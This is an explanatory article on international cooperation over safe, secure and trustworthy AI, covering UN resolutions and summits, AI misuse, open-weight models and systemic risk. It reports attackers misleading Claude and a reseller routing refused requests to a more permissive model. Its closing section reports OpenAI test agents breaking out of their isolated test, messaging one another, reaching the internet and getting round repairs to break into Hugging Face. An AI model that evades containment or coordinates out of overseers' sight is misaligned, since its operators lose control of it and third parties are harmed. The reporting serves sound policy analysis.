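# Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: international cooperation on misuse, systemic risk and reliability

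## What the phrase means and where governments discuss it

Governments have used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" since 2023 when discussing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) with one another. It appears in the title of a US presidential order, in documents of the G7 group of large industrial democracies and in resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly. In July 2026 it was one of four themes at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. None of the international texts requires a state to test or restrict any AI system. The phrase has lasted partly because it is broad enough to be endorsed both by ministers who worry about cyberattacks and by those who want affordable computing power.

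### The basic terms

The UN General Assembly has described "safe, secure and trustworthy" as a whole, without defining each adjective separately. *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually cited as resolution 78/265, applies the phrase to civilian AI systems that are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", that respect human rights, international law and privacy, and that serve sustainable development, from pre-design to decommissioning. It sets no threshold or test for any of these qualities.

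The words are narrower in technical use. A system is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm, whether it works or fails. It is secure if outsiders cannot steal it, tamper with it or turn it against its users. It is trustworthy if people who did not build it have evidence that gives them good reason to rely on it. A ship's navigation system might pass every safety test its maker ran and still be insecure because an attacker can feed it false positions. A foreign port authority that knows about neither the tests nor the flaw has no basis for trusting it.

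Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a gang clones a finance director's voice to order a bank transfer. Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through many connected systems, sectors or countries. For example, if banks on three continents all screened payments with one company's model, a fault in that model could block valid payments at all of them. Reliability is how consistently a system does its job under the conditions in which people use it. Hospital software that ranks emergency patients well in English but badly in Quechua has a reliability problem. A high-impact system is an AI system whose failure could seriously harm health, safety, rights or essential services, which includes the hospital software but not a film recommender with the same error rate.

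Misuse, systemic risk and reliability overlap. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for developers around the world, as the evaluation organisation METR reported the following month. (An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention.) The agents went outside the bounds of their test, so this was a failure of reliability. It also carried systemic risk, because so many developers download from Hugging Face that tampered files there could have reached users in many countries. If a person had deliberately directed the agents at Hugging Face, the same intrusion would have been misuse. The choice of category affects the remedy. Misuse calls for police work and access controls, unreliability for better testing, and systemic risk for less dependence on one supplier.

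*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed meeting of policy specialists where participants noted that the international safety reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk also appear in Chinese AI law.

EU law defines "systemic risk" differently from ordinary usage. The EU AI Act of 2024 reserves the term for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models, where those dangers could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, security or fundamental rights at scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The class roughly matches what people outside EU law call frontier models, the general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The legal term also covers misuse, since the code of practice that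 accompanies the Act counts help with chemical or biological weapons and with cyberattacks among the systemic risks. If one person builds such a weapon with a model's help, that is misuse in ordinary usage and a systemic risk under EU law. A failure that spreads through the banking sector from a small credit-scoring model is systemic in the ordinary sense but falls outside the EU category. "High-impact" is also confusing, because the Act uses "high-impact capabilities" for models and puts many of the AI systems used in hospitals or power grids under a separate label, "high-risk".

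### From a presidential order to resolution 78/265

Two documents using the phrase came out on 30 October 2023. President Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", in which he told his government to lead efforts towards an international framework for AI. The G7 leaders published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, with the stated aim of promoting safe, secure and trustworthy AI worldwide. They did so through the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started that May. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of one of the Geneva sessions, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, explained that developers follow the code to assess and reduce risks and to disclose how they manage them. President Trump revoked the US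 order in January 2025, when the wording was already in use at the UN.

The United States brought the phrase to the UN General Assembly in March 2024. The draft resolution of 11 March listed 55 sponsors, and China was not among them. Ten days later, China and 122 other countries backed the US proposal, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the Assembly adopted it without a vote, which means that no state insisted on one. This is weaker evidence of support than 193 votes in favour, since a government has little reason to object to a text that requires nothing of it.

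And the text costs little. Its central paragraph "encourages" states, where appropriate and in line with their own priorities, to do a long list of things. Several of them recur in every later proposal for cooperation:

- adopt domestic rules for AI that support innovation and safety together;
- promote internationally compatible ways to identify, test and reduce risks before release, which in practice means evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold;
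- let users and third parties report technical vulnerabilities, misuse and AI incidents after release, an AI incident being an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to actual harm;
- invest in safeguards, the measures that prevent or limit harm from a model, such as refusal training, access limits or monitoring;
- share information about risks and good practice "on mutually agreed terms".

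The Assembly's paragraph on reporting does not cover near misses, events that could have become incidents but caused no harm. The Assembly used its firmest language on human rights, calling on states to refrain from or cease using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. It also called on states to help developing countries gain access to AI, and stressed that the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy AI should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation. The UN first took up AI safety as a condition for development, and many governments still see it that way.

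The resolution is not binding, created no body to check what states do about it, and does not cover military AI. The UN General Assembly addressed military AI separately in resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which leaves out civilian AI. But the same general-purpose model can find software flaws for a hospital's security team and an army's cyber unit, and the civilian talks cover only the hospital's use.

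### Resolution 79/325 and the machinery it set up

In September 2024, UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular political meeting. The General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August 2025. The resolution again covers only the non-military domain.

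The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. Each year the Panel must give governments one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it may assess evidence but not tell governments what to do. The members came from a pool of more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

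The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the Panel's political counterpart. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and the Panel presents its report there. The resolution lists seven topics for the Dialogue, starting with the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The others include capacity gaps, human rights, open AI models and the interoperability of governance approaches, which means that different national rules can work together without being identical. Open models include open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

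Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, pick the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The resolution does not provide for a negotiated declaration at the first session. The co-chairs of the second session have the harder task of holding consultations among governments and agreeing on "common understandings on priority areas". The results feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual, but this review explains why someone at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise said it has a mandate to convene only once more.

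### Geneva, 6–7 July 2026

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE, a project that supports civil-society groups in digital policy, lists delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, puts attendance at nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants. Both country counts are below the UN's 193 member states, all of which could attend. Tammsaar acknowledged criticism that the organisers could not accommodate every member state, according to the Global Network Initiative's record of his remarks.

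The United Nations grouped the seven topics into four themes:

| Theme | Topics from resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Development of such systems; interoperability of governance approaches |
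| Human rights | Protection of rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

Because the third theme combined safety with interoperability, much of its session dealt with how national rules can fit together. Costa Rica's co-chair proposed shared terms and incident reports as steps towards mutual recognition, where one country accepts another's tests, audits or certificates. The day before, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had listed safety first, ahead of red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. One co-chair recalled in the session that Guterres had also asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Verification means that outsiders check whether a state or company keeps a commitment.

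Many governments had other priorities. The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and ITU reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Respondents chose to take part, so the ranking may not be representative, but it fits what delegations said at the meeting. Tanner and colleagues describe a US speech about adoption and economic growth, and an EU statement that warned against a race to the bottom. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements of Türkiye, Japan or the Group of 77 and China, the largest bloc of developing countries, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly invoked human rights law. Leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence of disagreement, but the Assembly included respect for human rights in its 2024 description of safe,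 secure and trustworthy AI, so a government's agreement to the phrase does not show which parts of it that government will press for.

The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's digital technology office (UN ODET), lists four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence": AI could do much for development if governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity; deep divides in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, especially children's, need protection throughout the AI life cycle; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The fourth area is the most relevant to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, because it includes the co-chairs' call for "inclusive and interoperable approaches" and greater coherence among existing initiatives. The four areas do not include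 an agreement on how to test a frontier model or whom to tell when one causes harm.

Unlike a negotiated text, a co-chairs' summary can include points that some states dislike, because no state can veto what its two writers record. But it also commits no state to anything. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs' acknowledgement that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The next co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, have until the session of 3–4 May 2027 in New York to narrow those differences. This will be difficult because, as Joris de Mooij writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the inclusiveness that gives a UN process its legitimacy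 also pulls its results towards the lowest common denominator.

### The other forums

Smaller groups have gone into more detail. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted general AI principles in 2019. Iida said in Geneva that Japan had based its domestic guidelines and its national AI law on these principles, and that the G7 had based the Hiroshima process on them too. The process has since gained a reporting framework, which its members updated in May 2026. But Tanner and colleagues point out that the G7 leaders' texts from Évian a month later did not mention the process.

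A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain. Host governments organise them outside the UN and also invite company executives.

| Summit | Date | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Declaration on AI risks by 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
| Seoul | May 2024 | Safety commitments by 16 companies; plan to link government AI safety institutes |
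| Paris | February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without US or UK signatures |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | Declaration by 86 countries, including the US and China |

The Seoul plan led to a network through which government testing bodies work together. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

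The signatories in New Delhi called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported that the declaration referred only to voluntary initiatives, with no concrete commitments to regulate the technology, and that critics found it too generic to protect the public. This criticism of the text is fair, but three times as many countries signed as at Bletchley, including the United States, which had not signed in Paris. China has meanwhile promoted its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026.

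Governments also discuss AI bilaterally. The United States and China held their first official meeting on its risks in Geneva in May 2024. Some participants in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought relations between the two countries would determine what the larger forums could achieve. They doubted that the General Assembly would deliver anything substantial that autumn unless the two first cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models or how to report systemic risk in finance.

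## Misuse: why one country's safeguards are not enough

A person who wants to misuse an AI system can usually choose among several. If a model made in one country refuses to help with a fraud, the fraudster can try a model made in another, or run an open-weight model on a rented computer. A government can impose strict safeguards on every AI company it regulates and still leave its citizens exposed to fraudsters who use a model from elsewhere. The least protected model a misuser can reach sets the level of protection for everyone, which is the weakest-link argument for international cooperation.

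### A worked example

Suppose that 20 suppliers each refuse a certain harmful request 95% of the time, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one complies is about 64%. If all 20 raise their refusal rate to 99%, that chance falls to about 18%. If 19 of them reach 99.9% but the last one drops to 50%, it is still about 51%.

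The independence assumption is a simplification. Suppliers that train on similar data and copy each other's policies tend to refuse the same requests. If all 20 refused exactly the same 95% of requests, a misuser's chance of success would stay at 5% however many suppliers they asked. At the other extreme, if 19 suppliers always refused and one always complied, the average refusal rate would still be 95%, but anyone who found the one that complied would succeed every time. Misusers can also look for the lax supplier, swap tips and reword requests, so an industry's average refusal rate is a poor guide to how well it protects people from misuse.

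The example also counts every compliant answer as a success, even though some models are too weak to help much. A better version of the argument is that misusers are limited by the most capable model whose safeguards they can get past. A refusal from the world's strongest model therefore hinders them only to the extent that the models they can still use are less capable.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, describes a case of each kind. In the first, a reseller platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. After Claude's filters blocked requests about research that could make a virus more dangerous, Anthropic found that the platform's developer had built a mechanism to send such requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but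 the operator was back within days. In the second, filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited a researcher doing similar work to two of its weakest models for several weeks, and the company judged that the help they gave was mostly clerical. These are Anthropic's own accounts of its safeguards, and it does not claim that the scientists meant harm. But they suggest that one supplier's refusals can reduce the help a user gets even without stopping the work.

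### Evidence from cyberattacks

In September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. The attackers had misled Claude about the purpose of that work. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

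PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported scepticism about the 80–90% figure, which outsiders cannot check against Claude's usage records. The weakest-link argument does not depend on that figure, because no single government had authority over everyone involved. The company that ran the model was American, Anthropic says the attackers worked for China, and the victims were in several countries.

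By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had taken up this way of working. One criminal group ran attacks for about three weeks with an AI access key stolen from a victim, so a supplier's checks on its paying customers would not have caught them. Attackers also use open-weight models. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who said that hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries.

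Controlled tests show more clearly what the models can do without expert help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, a late version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved range in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete on its own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend.

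These results are less informative about attacks on a well-run company, because the models started with access to the network, no defender was watching, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI describes the test networks as small and undefended, which also fits many real networks, such as those of small clinics and town councils.

### Evidence from biology

The evidence on biological misuse is weaker, and the most careful experiment so far found less effect from AI assistance than many experts expected. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Of these participants, 77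 were randomly assigned to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than how well the safeguards worked.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. The difference was not significant. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

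So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore cannot rule out a meaningful effect, though Hong and colleagues think it unlikely that the effect on a typical task exceeds 2.6-fold. The models tested are also more than a year old. AISI reported in December 2025 that models outperformed PhD-level experts on written questions about laboratory troubleshooting, but the trial shows that such scores reveal little about what a beginner can do in a laboratory. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Anthropic says it could show that its 2025 models were well short of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its newest models.

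The trial also left out two hurdles that a real misuser would face, because the researchers supplied both the materials and the laboratory.

### What open-weight models change

Because it controls access, a company that runs its own model as an online service can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten its filters and, if necessary, withdraw the model. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them to a private machine, where the developer cannot monitor their use. The copy retains its refusal training, but users can often remove it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes a joint paper by Microsoft and Nvidia, which states that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" after publication.

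A national law on AI services does not reach a model that somebody has already downloaded. A government can fine a domestic company that offers the model to the public, but it can hardly stop a criminal abroad from running a copy and attacking targets in its territory. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest is the moment before publication, and only the government of the developer's home country has direct authority over whether a model is published. Britain can test a Chinese model but cannot forbid its release, and China is in the same position with an American one.

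### The lag and what it buys

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 separate cyber tasks and on its simulated networks.

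| Open-weight model | Separate cyber tasks | "The Last Ones" network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with closed models released 4 months earlier | Level with a closed model released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with a closed model released 5 months earlier | Below a closed model released 7 months earlier |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which trailed by more than 7 months on the simulated network. AISI also warns that it may have slightly underestimated both models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them, and that the estimate covers only cyber tasks. Safeguards did little to prevent misuse in the tests, since V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and complied after a few repeat attempts. Price is no obstacle either, as a long run on the network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2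 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. While only a closed model can find a certain kind of software flaw, its developer can give defenders early access to find and repair such flaws before attackers get a similarly capable model without the safeguards. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it offered to selected organisations for defensive work and did not release generally. Four months may be enough for a large software company to repair its products, but a hospital that installs updates once a year gains much less, as does a country whose organisations were not selected.

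The gap between the best open and closed models may also have widened again. AISI had compared the open models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported joint tests by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models, and completed the whole attack once in 10 attempts. On a separate test of 41 known software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the leading models managed for 20 of the 41 on average. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting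 attacks. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, as TechInformed reported, so attackers anywhere can now run a model that occasionally takes over a small, undefended network unaided. Published weights had not yet given them the more reliable ability of the best closed models.

### The case for open release

Defenders of open-weight models argue that restricting them would cost more safety than it gains. Their practical case starts with access. Organisations can run an open model on their own machines, keep their data at home and adapt the model to a local language or task. They pay only for computing power, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model under them. The bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

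Access also matters for defence. Philip Rathle, the technology chief of a data company, told Cybernews that Hugging Face used open models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it could not get sufficiently capable closed ones. This example suggests that the lag does not simply favour defenders, since only those given access by a closed developer can use the time to prepare.

Publishing weights also helps independent researchers. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires direct access to a model's weights. If nobody published them, outsiders could do that research only with a developer's permission. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that open models also make it harder for a government to control access to information. The institute considers the loss of innovation and liberty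 under restrictions a greater risk than the security problem.

Repairing an open model does not stop deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a model without the safeguard will keep the old copy. This makes the usual analogy with open-source software less convincing. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that when everyone can see a model's flaws, people can also fix them, but the fix only helps users who want a safe model and install the repaired version.

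Both sides can cite the record of misuse. Most of the cases described above involved Claude, a closed model, so closing a model does not prevent misuse. But these cases are public because Anthropic could see them. Anthropic could analyse 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, while nobody can count how often people misuse private copies of an open model. Nobody can therefore tell from the known cases which kind of model people misuse more. Commercial interests also influence the debate, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open ones run on.

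The case for openness is strongest for the great majority of models, which are nowhere near the frontier in a dangerous field, and weakest for the few that are. DeepSeek made roughly this distinction in December 2026. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, the company may stop publishing the weights of any model at or beyond the frontier in a risk area such as cybercrime or biology, unless its own analysis documents a margin of safety. DeepSeek would judge that margin itself, and outsiders have had little published evidence so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

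### Where national action still works

The weakest-link argument covers only the model. Most harmful acts need more than a model, and their targets can be defended without any foreign government's consent. A country that repairs the software of its power grid protects it against attackers using any model, including one that no law could reach. A bank that confirms large transfers by calling the customer back on a known number is similarly protected against cloned voices, however convincing they are.

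The biology trial tested skill at the bench with everything provided. Someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen must also get the biological materials and a suitable laboratory, and a state can license the laboratories on its territory and check who buys what. AI advice does not remove those requirements, though it may help people look for a way round them. A determined buyer may also turn to a country with looser controls, so one state's controls on materials may not be enough either, but moving goods and equipment across a border is slower and easier to detect than downloading a file.

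Policing is strong against offenders at home but much weaker against those abroad, particularly if they work for another state. The argument that one country's safeguards are not enough is therefore strongest for cyberattacks and online fraud, where the attacker needs no materials and does not have to enter the victim's country.

Governments can also strengthen weak safeguards without a treaty if they see them as a danger to themselves. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba then released its newest flagship model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of theirs. The ban was still a draft at that point, and the companies made these changes voluntarily and can reverse them. Even so, which suppliers have the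 weakest safeguards can change from year to year.

### What cooperation has to supply

One country cannot set the safeguards for a model developed in another. A common minimum would do more to prevent misuse than further improvements by the strictest suppliers, as the example of the 20 suppliers shows. It could require suppliers of online services to refuse the same few categories of dangerous request, monitor for misuse and know who their resellers are. The equivalent for open-weight models is testing for dangerous abilities, which developers have to do before publication. Microsoft and Nvidia also recommend cryptographic signatures, which let users check that nobody has altered a file since its developer published it.

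The minimum would also have to cover copied models. According to the Los Angeles Times, a White House memo of April 2026 accused Chinese actors of copying US models on an industrial scale and stripping out their safeguards. The memo said they did this through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for governing open-source AI and securing its supply chain. Fewer than 30% also had such arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

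Suppliers and governments also need threat information from one another. The competitor that received the requests Claude had refused probably saw only an ordinary customer until Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists what mattered most for AI security. Information and incident sharing came second, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but those companies would gain less from this recommendation than from the ones on testing and auditing.

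The last requirement is warning before release. Z.AI set a precedent when it alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Without such a warning, organisations can have only days to prepare. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, so an organisation that first learned of the model's abilities from it had at most four days to prepare if Moonshot kept to its schedule.

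## Systemic risk: failures that spread across borders

Unlike misuse, a failure that spreads across borders does not require anyone to intend harm. It can spread in three ways: many users may depend on one model or provider, separate systems may react to one another, or an AI agent may act outside the network where its operator started it. Shared dependence on ordinary software has already caused large outages, and AI agents broke out of their test network in July 2026. The evidence that AI systems destabilise markets by reacting to one another is much weaker.

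### Many users, one provider

Suppose that ten hospitals each use AI software with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so this would effectively never happen. If all ten hospitals use one model that fails everywhere at once, the chance is 1%, or three to four days a year. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a day in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference.

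If software fails at one of ten hospitals, ambulances can go to the other nine, but if it fails at all ten at once, they have nowhere to go.

Even if only a tenth of each hospital's 1% daily risk of failure comes from a shared model and the rest from its own independent faults, all ten hospitals fail together about once in 1,000 days. If all of the risk comes from the model, splitting the hospitals evenly between two independent models cuts the chance that all ten fail on a given day from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But two products with different names may run on the same underlying model or in the same data centre, in which case using a second supplier adds little protection.

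Sharing can still be the better choice. A large provider may run its model more reliably than ten hospitals could run their own. If sharing cuts the daily failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the hospitals gain overall unless ten failures on one day do more than ten times as much damage as ten failures on separate days. They probably don't if the software schedules routine appointments, but they might if it ranks emergency patients.

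Borders make the concentration harder to see. If the ten hospitals were in ten countries, each health ministry would see one hospital with a 1% failure rate, and only the provider would know that all ten hospitals used the same model.

The best-known recent example is the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to widely used security software disabled computers around the world. It did not involve AI. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the losses at about $5.4 billion. The outage shows that one supplier's mistake can stop work in many countries within hours, but it does not show how often AI models will fail in this way.

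### Systems that react to one another

Systems can also fail together when they share no supplier. Suppose ten investment funds in different countries each let an AI agent sell a bond once the bond's price has fallen by 2% in a day, and each sale pushes the price down by another percentage point. Bad news that lowers the price by 2% then sets off all ten sales, and the bond ends the day down 12%. If the funds' thresholds were instead 2%, 4%, 6% and so on, the first sale would take the fall to 3% and the others would not happen.

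Every agent in this example works as its owner intended. The damage comes from their similarity, so testing any one agent would not reveal it. Buying from different suppliers helps only if the products respond differently, and models trained on similar data may not.

In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank warned that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify price swings and shortages of ready cash. Nobody yet knows how strong this effect would be.

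### What financial regulators have observed

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and can recommend policies but not impose them. Its work on AI has focused on dependence on technology providers. The FSB's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) describes global technology providers gaining control of more of the AI supply chain. In the accompanying press release, the FSB (2025) names three vulnerabilities: how critical a provider's service is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a bank could switch to another provider. In the hospital example, these correspond to how much harm a failure would cause, how many hospitals use the same model, and whether another model is available.

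Regulators have little data on these risks. Central Banking's *FSB urges tighter oversight of AI adoption in finance* reports that the FSB found authorities' monitoring to be at an early stage, with gaps in the data caused by inconsistent definitions and reporting rules. A supervisor would therefore struggle to say how many banks would have to stop work if one model failed.

In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He considered cyber risk the most immediate concern, according to the FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his argument that frontier models may make attacks faster and cheaper, and that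 because many banks rely on the same few service providers, a successful attack on one provider could undermine confidence in the whole system.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) released for comment a set of sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, with the final version due that October. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend them as an international standard or design them for the risks of frontier models, though some would help with those risks too. The practices encourage institutions and supervisors to share information across jurisdictions.

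The regulators can thus point to observed events when they warn about common suppliers, but their case about AI rests mostly on inference. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on a single provider of critical software. The outages are good evidence about dependence, since banks that rent AI models over the internet also need cloud services, but they do not show that a model's own errors have spread through the banking system.

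The Bank's most prominent AI warning in November was about the debt of companies building AI data centres. They were on course to issue more than $305 billion of it in 2026, and the Bank feared that losses on it could spread. That risk comes from investors' bets on AI and would exist even if no bank used an AI model.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents acting outside the network where their operator started them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that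 the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents in training leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the agents' activity; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
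| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the compromised internal system offline, repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents get round the repairs, reach the internet and set up a new message board |
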